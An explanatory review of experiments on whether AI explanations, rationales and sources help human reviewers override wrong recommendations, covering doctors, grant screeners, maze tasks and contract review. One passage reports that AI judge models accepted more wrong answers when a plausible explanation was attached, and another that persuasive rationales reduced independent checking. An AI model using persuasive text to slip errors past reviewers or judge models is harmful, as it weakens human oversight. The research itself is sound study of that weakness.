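Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), recorded participants' own judgments before showing them the AI's advice. In an online experiment in March 2025, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time in the experiment. About half of the participants saw a SHAP explanation with each recommendation, the rest saw the recommendation alone, and none received feedback.

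On average, each participant switched from a right answer to wrong advice 0.995 times and from a wrong answer to right advice 0.6 times. Seeing the AI's advice therefore reduced each person's correct decisions by about 0.4 out of 12. These averages include both groups, so they measure the effect of poor advice rather than of explanations.

Matschak and colleagues state in their abstract that explanations create transparency, which leads people to trust the AI's competence and to hold it responsible for the outcome, and that both make people more likely to abandon right answers. The direct difference between participants who saw explanations and those who did not is much weaker than this suggests. The correlation between seeing explanations and abandoning right answers was 0.105, below the roughly 0.14 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level with 200 participants. Together with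 the reported averages and spreads, that works out at about 0.29 more abandoned right answers and about 0.08 more corrected wrong ones per person over the 12 cars.

The stronger claim comes from a statistical model relating participants' questionnaire answers to their behaviour. People who saw explanations rated the AI as somewhat more transparent. Those who rated it as more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible for the result, and people who gave higher ratings on those two measures abandoned right answers more often. With competence and responsibility ratings held constant, people who rated the AI as more transparent abandoned right answers less often. The associations through competence and responsibility were stronger, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent switched more often to its wrong answers and, to almost exactly the same degree,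 to its right ones.

Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations. Participants filled in the questionnaire after all 12 decisions, so their decisions could have influenced their questionnaire answers, rather than the other way around. Someone who had just replaced several of her own answers with the AI's might well say that the AI was responsible for the outcome. The experiment therefore gives a plausible account of how explanations could mislead people, but only weak evidence that these explanations did.

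### Experiments with doctors

Professionals might use explanations better, because they can judge whether the listed reasons make sense. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 86 intensive-care doctors, 31 of them consultants. Each doctor saw 16 patient cases on a computer and prescribed doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, and the AI's doses with a simple list of the most important inputs.

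The AI's suggestion shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with those of doctors who saw no advice for the same patients. When the suggestion came with an explanation, the average shift was 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. The AI's advice clearly influenced the doctors, but the explanation did not measurably increase that influence. The doctors also did not take noticeably longer over cases with an explanation.

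After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average rating of 2.22, and consultants gave 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor had followed the explained suggestions. A hospital that asked its staff which explanations help them would therefore have learned little about which ones change prescriptions.

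Nagendran and colleagues could measure how far a dose moved, but not whether the change was good for the patient. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors disagree about the best doses for these patients, and without a reference answer the researchers could not divide the doctors' departures from the AI's advice into correct and wrong overrides. They list several possible reasons why the explanations made no difference: the recommendation may already have had as much influence as it could, the explanation may have been too basic, or doctors facing repeated difficult decisions may have settled early on a habit of using or ignoring it. Several doctors also commented that the inputs in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible.

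Diagnosis is easier to score. Ud Din and colleagues describe several experiments that compared an AI's diagnosis alone with the same diagnosis plus a visual explanation:

- Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate when colour-coded heatmaps accompanied the AI's predictions.
- Twenty-eight clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. They did best with the simplest AI display. The added detail also made the system harder to understand and left their trust in it unchanged.
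- Ninety-two radiologists made 2,760 decisions in an experiment with explanations that the researchers had designed by hand. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced the radiologists' acceptance of wrong AI suggestions.

The experiment with 92 radiologists bears most directly on overrides because it examined what happened when the AI was wrong. The review left it out of the main count, which covers only explanations generated by an AI method, because its explanations were made by hand. In a separate eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, which suggests that the explanations did not alert them to unsafe advice.

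During real clinical work in an emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients, and did not change their diagnoses. The AI was highly accurate, so bad advice doesn't explain this result. Because the physicians received the prediction and the heatmap together, the study can't show whether either would have had a different effect alone.

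### The pooled effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies used tasks with right and wrong answers and assigned different people to different conditions. Haag compared people who had AI advice and explanations with unaided people (4,589 participants) and with people who had AI advice without explanations (7,706 participants).

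Haag expresses the results in standard deviations, which measure how much accuracy varies from person to person. In the loan experiment by Jakubik and colleagues, one standard deviation was about 11 percentage points. The right-hand column of the table uses that figure to give a sense of scale.

| AI advice with explanations, compared with | Pooled difference (standard deviations) | Approximate percentage points |
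|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 5.7 |
| AI advice alone, all studies | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| AI advice alone, low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| AI advice alone, some concerns about bias | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| AI advice alone, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 3.1 |

The large figure in the first row mostly reflects the value of having an AI's advice. Adding an explanation to that advice raises accuracy by about one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval for this effect is 0.01 to 0.16 standard deviations. Haag judged risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment and the exclusion of participants after assignment, and the studies with the most problems reported the largest benefits. Without the four high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07 standard deviations and is no longer statistically significant.

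A 2022 meta-analysis, also led by Max Schemmer, covered only nine articles. It too found an overall benefit from AI with explanations, but only a small, non-significant gain over AI advice alone. Haag attributes the lack of significance to the small number of studies. The newer analysis, which adds four years of experiments and covers three times as many articles, gives a more precise estimate of the added effect, at about the same size.

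An experiment would need almost 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small (0.09 standard deviations). Cau and Spano had 48 per group, and Jakubik and colleagues had about 40. Their null results rule out a dramatic improvement but are compatible with a gain of one percentage point.

Haag's only outcome was final accuracy, so a pooled effect near zero could hide a drop in wrong overrides offset by a rise in missed errors, like the one under Bundle A. Haag also could not test whether the AI's accuracy mattered, because most studies did not report the relevant measures or were too similar.

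The count in Ud Din and colleagues' review looks much more favourable, but it doesn't show how often explanations improved decisions. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, six a mixed one, four none and one a negative one. The baseline in these studies could be either AI without an explanation or no AI at all. The review's positive examples include the study of neurosurgeons, in which almost all of the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% came before they saw an explanation.

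A count like this also gives every study equal weight. Across all 51 studies in the review, the median number of clinicians was ten, and two of the before-and-after studies that reported better accuracy had nine and four. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. They describe diagnostic results for three of these, the studies of the neurosurgeons, the breast cancer clinicians and the emergency physicians, and none found a significant gain from the explanation. The six mixed results often showed accuracy improving when the model was right and falling when it was wrong.

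The two reviews also differ on which kind of explanation works best. Ud Din and colleagues favour example-based methods, in which they include counterfactuals, over heatmaps and other displays of input importance. Haag finds no significant difference between types, with estimates of 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The margin of error for examples includes both a useful benefit and some harm. The strongest study behind Ud Din and colleagues' preference had 118 non-expert participants, and the advantages they report from it are in understanding, trust and satisfaction. In a smaller study of 16 clinicians, accuracy did rise, from 78.8% to 80.9%, when similar cases accompanied the task. That result is worth following up, but it is too little evidence to settle which type an organisation should buy.

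### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement between studies is due to chance. In Haag's comparison with AI advice alone, sampling error accounts for about half of the variation between results. When Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 estimates, that share rose to about 85%. This suggests that most experiments are noisy measurements of a similar, small effect, with a few real exceptions, although removing outliers is bound to make the remaining results look more consistent.

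The accuracy of the AI is a more systematic cause. The same change in people's behaviour can help or harm depending on how often the recommendations are right. Take the participants in the loan experiment who saw predicted outcomes. Compared with people who saw the recommendation alone, they accepted about 4 percentage points more of the right recommendations and 9 points more of the wrong ones. With an AI that was right two times out of three, this lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points. If people had behaved in the same way with other AIs, the result would have been:

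- at 50% AI accuracy, a loss of about 2.5 points
- at about 69%, no change
- at 90%, a gain of about 2.7 points

A researcher who had used the 90% system could have reported that predicted outcomes improve lending decisions. People would probably override a more accurate AI less often to begin with, so the real figures would differ. Still, when the AI is very accurate, a favourable result is weak evidence that the explanation helped anyone recognise an error.

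*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 pilot, included only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct. Accepting the advice more often could only improve accuracy, and participants had no chance to miss an error. The favourable result in the title therefore does not show how clinicians would respond to wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues used a system that was right 50% of the time, so following its advice more often gains nothing on average unless people can tell which advice to follow. This is a stricter test of judgement, although few organisations would deploy such an inaccurate system.

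Results also depend on what the explanation shows. It can help a reviewer decide when to override only if it looks different when the recommendation is wrong. The list of inputs in Ana's case was the same whether the transfers were wages or a repaid loan. A reliable heatmap might reveal an error if the model had based its diagnosis on a part of the scan unrelated to the disease. But ten radiologists who assessed heatmaps for prostate scans rated them poorly, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. When that happens, a radiologist can't easily tell whether the model relied on the wrong part of the scan or the heatmap misrepresents which part it relied on.

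In another study with the same kind of scan, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts, with positive results for understanding, trust and scoring accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues take the contrast between the studies as evidence that the type of explanation matters at least as much as whether one is given. The contrast is suggestive at best, because the studies had different designs and very few participants.

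People also appear to respond to the mere presence of an explanation. In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), cited by Jakubik and colleagues, participants followed the AI significantly more often when it gave explanations, even if these contained random content. Nagendran and colleagues describe another experiment in which explanations increased the AI's influence, but good explanations did so no more than poor ones. Random content can't help anyone identify an error, so if it increases acceptance as much as a genuine explanation does, people are treating the explanation as a sign of competence and not reading it for reasons. That would explain why Bansal and colleagues saw acceptance rise for both right and wrong recommendations.

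Finally, a reviewer can make better use of an explanation when she knows something the model does not. Suppose Ana has phoned the benefits office and told the caseworker about the loan. The list of inputs shows that the system considered only incoming payments and could not have taken the loan into account. This gives the caseworker a specific reason to doubt the recommendation.

Experiments rarely create this situation. In both loan experiments, the feature-based explanations covered facts about the applicant that participants could already see, and participants had no other information about the case. They could outperform the model only by weighing the same facts better, which is hard for people with little or no experience of lending. The intensive-care doctors had years of expertise, but they read written cases and could not watch how a patient responded to treatment. So the small average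 effects come largely from settings where the human had little to add. Explanations might do more for a reviewer with her own knowledge of the case, although the emergency physicians, who had their patients in front of them, changed none of their diagnoses.

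## Experiments with rationales written by language models

A rationale written by a language model does not necessarily reflect how the recommendation was produced, unlike a list of inputs calculated from the model that made the recommendation.

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used one model to make recommendations and another to justify them. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then received the person's profile and the forest's prediction, with a prompt asking how each fact could support that prediction. For a person with ten years of education, GPT-4 wrote that this might be slightly too little for a well-paid job and so made a high income less likely. Because the prompt asked only for supporting reasons, GPT-4 had to justify wrong predictions as well as right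 ones. Li and colleagues treat the text as GPT-4's own justification, which does not necessarily match how the forest reached its prediction.

A language model can also turn a read-out into prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Martens and colleagues that did this with SHAP figures and counterfactuals. General users found the prose more convincing than the original explanation in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. They also tended to understand the predictive model's reasoning much better from prose based on SHAP. But the prose did not change whether their decisions agreed with the predictive model's.

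### The MIT Solve field experiment

The largest test of such rationales on real cases was at MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures. Its staff reject about half of all applications in a first screening. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes an experiment from spring 2024 with 48 proposals, drawn at random from the 531 submitted to a challenge on global health equity. The 228 screeners were 72 experts (Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 non-experts, nearly all students.

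A proposal had to be complete and intelligible, have reached at least the prototype stage, address the challenge question, use technology, and be good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time. Solve's screeners regard the first and last of these five criteria as subjective and the other three as objective.

GPT-4 assessed each proposal on each criterion, with some of Solve's past decisions as examples. It wrote step-by-step reasoning, then a short explanation, then a score for how likely the proposal was to meet the criterion. Each part influenced what came after it, so the reasoning affected the score. But Lane and colleagues do not regard the reasoning as a trace of how the model decided, and they note that the same prompt can yield a different score and rationale on another run. They counted any score below 75% as a "fail". They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and chose it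 because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the proposals. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 proposals and failing 28.

Each screener worked in two of three conditions, in random order:

- **Human only:** the screener saw the application and no recommendation.
- **Recommendation only:** the screener also saw GPT-4's pass or fail on each criterion.
- **Recommendation with rationale:** the screener also saw about 200 words of argument for each of those verdicts.

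Screeners in every condition could read the full application, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per proposal. They made 3,002 decisions in total.

The table shows how often those decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation. The two bottom rows follow from the pass rates and differences that Lane and colleagues report.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Human only | Recommendation only | With rationale |
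|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The human-only column shows how often screeners reached the same decision as GPT-4. It does not measure adherence, because these screeners had no recommendation to follow.

Overall, screeners who saw a rationale overrode 25% of recommendations, compared with 27% for screeners who saw the same recommendations without one. The difference came from proposals that GPT-4 recommended failing on subjective grounds, where rationales lowered the override rate from 56% to 44%. This is the working paper's headline figure of 12 percentage points (11.5 before rounding). On objective criteria, the two groups did not differ significantly.

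A plausible reason is that a screener can check in the application whether a prototype exists, so an argument adds little, while it is harder to check whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time. Screeners told the researchers that they tend to give a proposal the benefit of the doubt when they see no clear reason to reject it, and a rationale supplies such a reason. Rationales also had more room to raise agreement on subjective criteria, because a recommendation alone had already brought agreement on objective failures to 82%.

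Expertise gave little protection. The effects on rejections were similar for experts and non-experts.

A later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), leads with the finding that "screeners with AI" were 19% more likely to align with its recommendations. That wording covers both groups that saw recommendations, so the comparison is apparently with people who worked alone. The working paper's results fit this reading if 19% means percentage points. Agreement there rose from 54% to 73% with a bare recommendation and to 75% with a rationale, whereas a relative increase of 19% would have taken it only to 64%. The figure therefore mostly measures the influence of the recommendation, and quoting it as the effect of adding a rationale would be misleading.

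### Scoring quality without an objective answer

The researchers needed reference answers to score the extra adherence, and the only available standard for "good enough to deserve a reviewer's time" is other people's judgement.

In the working paper, Lane and colleagues had external judges rate proposals on several dimensions of quality. Screeners who saw only the recommendation selected better proposals than those who also saw a rationale or those who worked without AI. In the conference version, they report that both AI groups outperformed people working alone and that rationales did not improve quality further. They also mention evidence that rationales may lead screeners to reject a larger number of unconventional proposals with high potential.

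Accounts of the latest version appeared in August and September 2026. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post on a technology company's blog, four human experts now supplied the reference answers. Wright's (2026) trade-press article, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the paper as finding that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Wright calls all 228 screeners experienced, although two-thirds were non-experts.

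The latest version also analyses what its authors call productive overrides, in which a screener checks a persuasive recommendation independently and correctly rejects it. Wright quotes the authors' conclusion that rationales suppress these overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Okoone reports that screeners given rationales advanced fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced. Where GPT-4 had recommended failure, that means fewer wrong overrides and more missed errors. Neither account gives the error rates, so readers cannot work out from them how the increase in one kind of mistake compares with the decrease in the other.

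The three versions differ on whether people with rationales did better than people working alone. All three report that people with rationales did no better than people given only a recommendation, which is the comparison that matters to an organisation deciding whether to add rationales.

That result still depends on how strict the judges were. Screeners passed 68% of proposals when working alone, 62% with a recommendation and 57% with a rationale. A stricter panel would have found more of the extra rejections justified, and rationales would have looked better. The organisers wanted to reject more than half of the proposals, because later stages have limited capacity. The result also rests on far fewer proposals than the number of decisions suggests. The reported agreement rates imply that GPT-4 failed about 17 proposals on subjective grounds, and the main effect of the rationales depends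 on how screeners responded to those.

### Whether screeners still looked at the application

Lane and colleagues logged mouse clicks in three of their four sessions, but not in the one with Solve's own staff. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it. Among screeners who saw a rationale, 2.7 times as many clicks went with 33% higher odds of passing the proposal, relative to the pattern among people working alone. Among those who saw only the recommendation, the relationship was in the same direction but weaker and not statistically significant.

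On subjective failures, by contrast, screeners who saw only a recommendation were less likely to override it when they clicked more. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners searched the application for whatever had led GPT-4 to reject it, while those who also saw a rationale could read the reason there and stop looking.

This fits the idea that rationales replace checking, but clicks are weak evidence for it. The researchers randomly assigned the rationales but not the clicking, so screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked because they wanted support for an override. Clicks also do not show whether screeners understood what they opened.

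Eye tracking comes closer to measuring what people read. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that when a scheduling tool explained its advice, users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on, but did not accept significantly more advice. An explanation can evidently take attention away from the case without changing the override rate, and that loss would not show up in a log of approvals.

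The countdown at MIT Solve probably made it harder for screeners to pay attention to both the rationales and the application. With an hour per proposal, they might have read both. At about 240 words a minute, one 200-word rationale takes 50 seconds to read, a third of the time available, and five would take more than four minutes. Decision times did not differ between the conditions, so any time screeners spent on rationales left them less time for the application.

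Rationales can also help people find errors. Cohen and colleagues found that, on law school admission questions, rationales raised the rate of agreement with right AI answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and the rate of recovery from wrong ones from 27.5% to 47.5%. These questions contain everything a reader needs to judge the argument, but a rationale about a health start-up's prospects may rest on claims that no screener can check in two and a half minutes.

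### Choosing when to show a rationale, and which one

If a rationale makes people more likely to accept a recommendation, it might help those who are too sceptical and harm those who are too trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to use this effect. Participants, including medical doctors choosing among four diagnoses, each worked through 30 problems. They answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

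When no special measures were in place, doctors' trust ratings after one case predicted their mistakes on the next. Among cases where the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then varied what people saw according to their latest rating:

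- At low trust, an explanation supporting the AI's answer reduced wrong overrides.
- At high trust, a counter-explanation, which gives reasons why the AI might be wrong, reduced missed errors.
- A forced pause reduced missed errors but not wrong overrides.

In the best results across the experiments, the explanations cut the two kinds of mistake by 38% and improved accuracy by 20%. The experiments with doctors had only 20 people in each condition.

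The supporting explanations could have reduced wrong overrides simply by making people more compliant. But doctors who always switched to the AI's answer would have lost accuracy, because they were right 74% of the time on their own and the AI was right 71% of the time. To gain from the advice, they had to choose when to switch. The AI's stated confidence gave them a good basis for choosing, because the researchers had matched it to the AI's real accuracy in this task.

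A benefits office could not easily copy the method, because caseworkers rarely learn the right answer after a decision and would have to report their trust repeatedly. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough to identify when trust was high or low.

Before adapting which arguments people saw, Li and colleagues compared ways of presenting them on two tasks: predicting income, where a random forest was 76% accurate, and predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, where another forest was 62% accurate. One group saw only the recommendation, another saw GPT-4's arguments about all seven or eight facts at once, and another saw the arguments one at a time in random order and marked whether they agreed with each. Neither way of presenting the arguments significantly improved accuracy.

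They then used data from earlier participants to build a model of how each argument changes people's decisions. A program used that model to pick the argument with the highest expected benefit, showed it, and decided whether to show another. People who saw the arguments it chose were significantly more accurate, missed fewer of the AI's errors, and saw fewer arguments than people who received the arguments in other ways.

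In their summary of these results, Li and colleagues do not claim that wrong overrides fell. Wrong overrides may have increased, but any increase must have been smaller than the drop in missed errors, because accuracy rose and both tasks have only two possible answers.

The gain comes with a shift in judgment from the reviewer to the program. To steer people away from wrong recommendations and towards right ones, the program needs some indication of which are which. An organisation that has such an indication could also give it directly to the reviewer or use it to correct the recommendation. A reviewer who sees only the arguments most likely to move her towards a chosen answer is less independent of the system than one who sees all of them, even if she makes fewer mistakes.

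### When AI systems judge the answers

Organisations also use AI models to judge other models' answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 such models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. They varied the explanation but kept the answer the same.

With a plain justification attached, the models rejected 29.7% of wrong answers on average, compared with 42.4% without one. They also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. In signal-detection terms, their criterion moved clearly towards acceptance, while the average change in d′ was close to zero. Average accuracy fell by less than two points, so it did not reflect most of the loss in error detection. Texts written to persuade, using 41 different techniques, had about the same average effect as plain justifications.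 Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was attached.

These results suggest a mechanism worth looking for in people. A coherent argument for an answer may make them more willing to accept it without making errors easier to see. At MIT Solve, the drop in overrides on subjective criteria would fit that mechanism, as would the reported mix of fewer wrong overrides and more missed errors.

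These experiments are not evidence that human reviewers work this way. Unlike a model, a human reviewer can get tired, worry about having to justify an override, or draw on a phone call with the claimant. Two findings also suggest that models and people respond differently to explanations. When Cai and colleagues attached an explanation belonging to another question, all 14 models became more likely to reject the answer, whereas people in Lai and Tan's experiment followed the AI more often when its explanations contained random content.

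## Experiments that give reviewers evidence they can check

Rationales helped people find errors on law school admission questions, where the reader had everything she needed to test the argument. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations in general improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person check whether the recommendation is right. A justification invented afterwards is good enough if the reviewer can use it to test the answer, even if it doesn't describe how the system reached that answer. An exact list of a large model's weights is useless to her because she can't test anything with it.

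### When checking takes less work than deciding

The argument makes four demands on the case and the reviewer:

1. The reviewer has to tell right recommendations from wrong ones case by case. Knowing that a system is right 90% of the time doesn't help her pick out the other 10%.
2. Checking the answer must take clearly less effort than working it out. Otherwise she may as well decide the case herself, or accept the recommendation and save the effort.
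3. She must know enough to recognise a right answer when she sees one.
4. The material must contain the answer. Two loan applicants can have identical files, and one repays while the other defaults. No document in either file could have told the lender which was which.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Finding a way out of a large maze is slow, but following a line someone else has drawn is quick, and a line that crosses a wall is visibly wrong. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions can take extremely long to find but little time to check. The check may work in one direction only. A valid line proves the maze has a way out, but a line through a wall doesn't prove there is none.

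Ana's case meets all four demands. Whether her three payments were wages is a question about the past, her bank statements largely answer it, and a caseworker who knows the rule can read them in a minute or two. If the system had instead predicted that Ana would commit fraud next year, no bundle could have settled whether she would.

A list of influential inputs usually fails the second demand. Fok and Weld explain that a system can be wrong for a plausible reason, so the list looks fine. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a reviewer who spots the bad reason may then reject a right answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to decide the case from scratch.

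Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 earlier results. In five, the explanation allowed people to check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did equally well with only the recommendation and a confidence score. This pattern is almost too neat, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking when the results were already known. They classified Bansal and colleagues' rationales for logical reasoning questions as not allowing checking, yet rationales for similar questions helped Cohen and colleagues' participants catch errors. Experiments that deliberately vary how much effort checking takes are better evidence.

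### Effort against benefit

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five such studies with 731 online participants. On their account, accepting a wrong recommendation is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. A simple version says that a person will check when

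chance that the recommendation is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × value of catching it > effort of checking

Participants had to find which of four exits they could reach from the start of a maze. A simulated AI recommended one and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually a coloured line from the start to the recommended exit. When the recommendation was wrong, the line went through a wall.

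| Comparison | Effect on missed errors |
|---|---|
| Line against recommendation alone, small and medium mazes | No clear difference |
| Line against recommendation alone, large mazes | Fewer with the line |
| Line against the same route in words ("left, up, right…"), medium and large mazes | Fewer with the line |
| Route in words against recommendation alone, all sizes | No clear difference |
| Bonus of $0.50 per correct maze against $0.01, large mazes | Fewer with the larger bonus |

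Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the line would also help in medium mazes, but it did not. Otherwise the results fit their account well. The line also raised accuracy in large mazes, although that finding comes from an exploratory analysis. Another version turned the line blue where it crossed a wall, and the people who saw that version accepted no wrong recommendations. That group had only 15 people, so the true rate could easily be above zero.

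The comparison most relevant to evidence bundles is between the line and the written route. Both contain the same information, but the written route helped no more than having no explanation. Similarly, an office could truthfully say that a caseworker had the January transfer if it was on page 31 of a scanned bank statement, but it might not help the caseworker there.

The bonus result suggests that better evidence can't solve the problem of reviewers having too little reason to check it. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking catches every error, a check is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one. Ana's caseworker may have less reason to check than either group. Ana benefits if the caseworker catches the mistake, but the caseworker then has to spend 40 minutes on an override instead of five on an approval. If the caseworker's manager counts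 finished cases, the caseworker has an incentive not to open the bank statements.

These studies also made errors unusually easy to catch, because every wrong recommendation came with a visible flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this on purpose, to keep the quality of the explanations from affecting the results. The studies are therefore good evidence that effort matters when the material exposes the error, but they don't show how often real material does so.

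### Answers with sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested a setup closer to what people use every day. They gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both the explanation and the links. The researchers prepared these materials using real AI products, and the linked pages were genuine and mostly accurate.

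The override rates in the table follow from the agreement rates that Kim and colleagues report.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 51.5% |

When people saw only an answer, they overrode right answers more often than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

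Explanations made people override both right and wrong answers less often, as in most of the earlier experiments. With links alone, people overrode more wrong answers and fewer right ones, which is what an evidence bundle is supposed to achieve. A rough signal-detection calculation from the group averages gives a sensitivity (d′) of −0.33 with a bare answer and 0.15 with links. The criterion is nearly the same in those two conditions (0.61 and 0.55) but rises to 0.86 with an explanation alone. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the gain in catching errors.

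Links alone would not always be the best choice, though. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would reach about 74% accuracy with explanations and links, and 69% with links alone. They would still catch the most errors with links alone.

This result is odd because few people used the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. Participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had links, and spent about twice as long on those answers (2.1 minutes against 1.1). When Theta was wrong, final accuracy was 37% if the participant had opened a link, 24% if links were available but unopened, and 20% if there were none. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people clicked more. When Theta was wrong, participants who had opened a link still gave its answer 63% of the time.

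So part of the effect probably came from something other than reading. Forty-five participants wrote that they had overridden Theta because a source contradicted it, but 29 wrote that they did so because there were no links. The second reason is a reaction to the format, and it would make people reject bare answers whether or not the answers were right.

Checking a link also takes effort, because the reader has to open a page, find the relevant line and compare it with the answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, which readers could notice without opening a link. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation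 contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. This fits the idea that people catch more errors when they can check an explanation without looking elsewhere, though with only three contradictory explanations, the particular questions could account for some of the gap.

### When reading the source is most of the job

Sometimes no passage is short enough to save the reviewer much work. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, gave confidentiality agreements to people with legal or administrative training. Participants had up to seven minutes per agreement to decide whether a statement agreed with it, contradicted it or concerned something it didn't discuss. A language model recommended an answer, with its confidence. Some participants then saw the agreement with the words that had most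 influenced the model highlighted, and others saw the three training examples that had influenced it most. A highlighted clause can serve as a citation that proves the answer, but neither kind of explanation is chosen for that purpose.

In every condition, people working with the model scored at least 9.5 points lower than the model alone on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues conclude that recommendations, with or without explanations, did not let people work faster without losing accuracy. The main study had no group working without AI, so we can't tell from it whether the recommendations saved time or reduced accuracy.

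In the cases the model got wrong, people were right 26.9% of the time when they received feedback but no explanation, and 14.8% of the time when they also saw highlights. These percentages fit seven contracts out of 26 and four out of 27, and a difference of three contracts is too little evidence to justify redesigning a screen.

The researchers' explanation is more useful than these figures. To judge the recommendation, a person has to read enough of the contract to form her own opinion, and by then she has done most of the review herself. This does not meet Fok and Weld's second demand. A claim that the contract says something can be easy to check because one clause proves it, but checking that the contract never mentions something can require reading all of it.

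Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore suggest sending people only the cases that the model has probably got wrong. At the reading speeds they observed, reviewing their test set this way would take 14 hours instead of 123. But someone has to identify those cases first, and the researchers' best automatic method found only 30% of the model's errors.

### Evidence for and against each option

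All the material so far came with a single recommended answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes removing the recommendation, an approach he calls evaluative AI. His example is a doctor examining a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The screen shows which diagnoses are likely, and the doctor picks one to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she might see that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. She then decides. Miller hopes she will consider several possibilities instead of fixing on the first.

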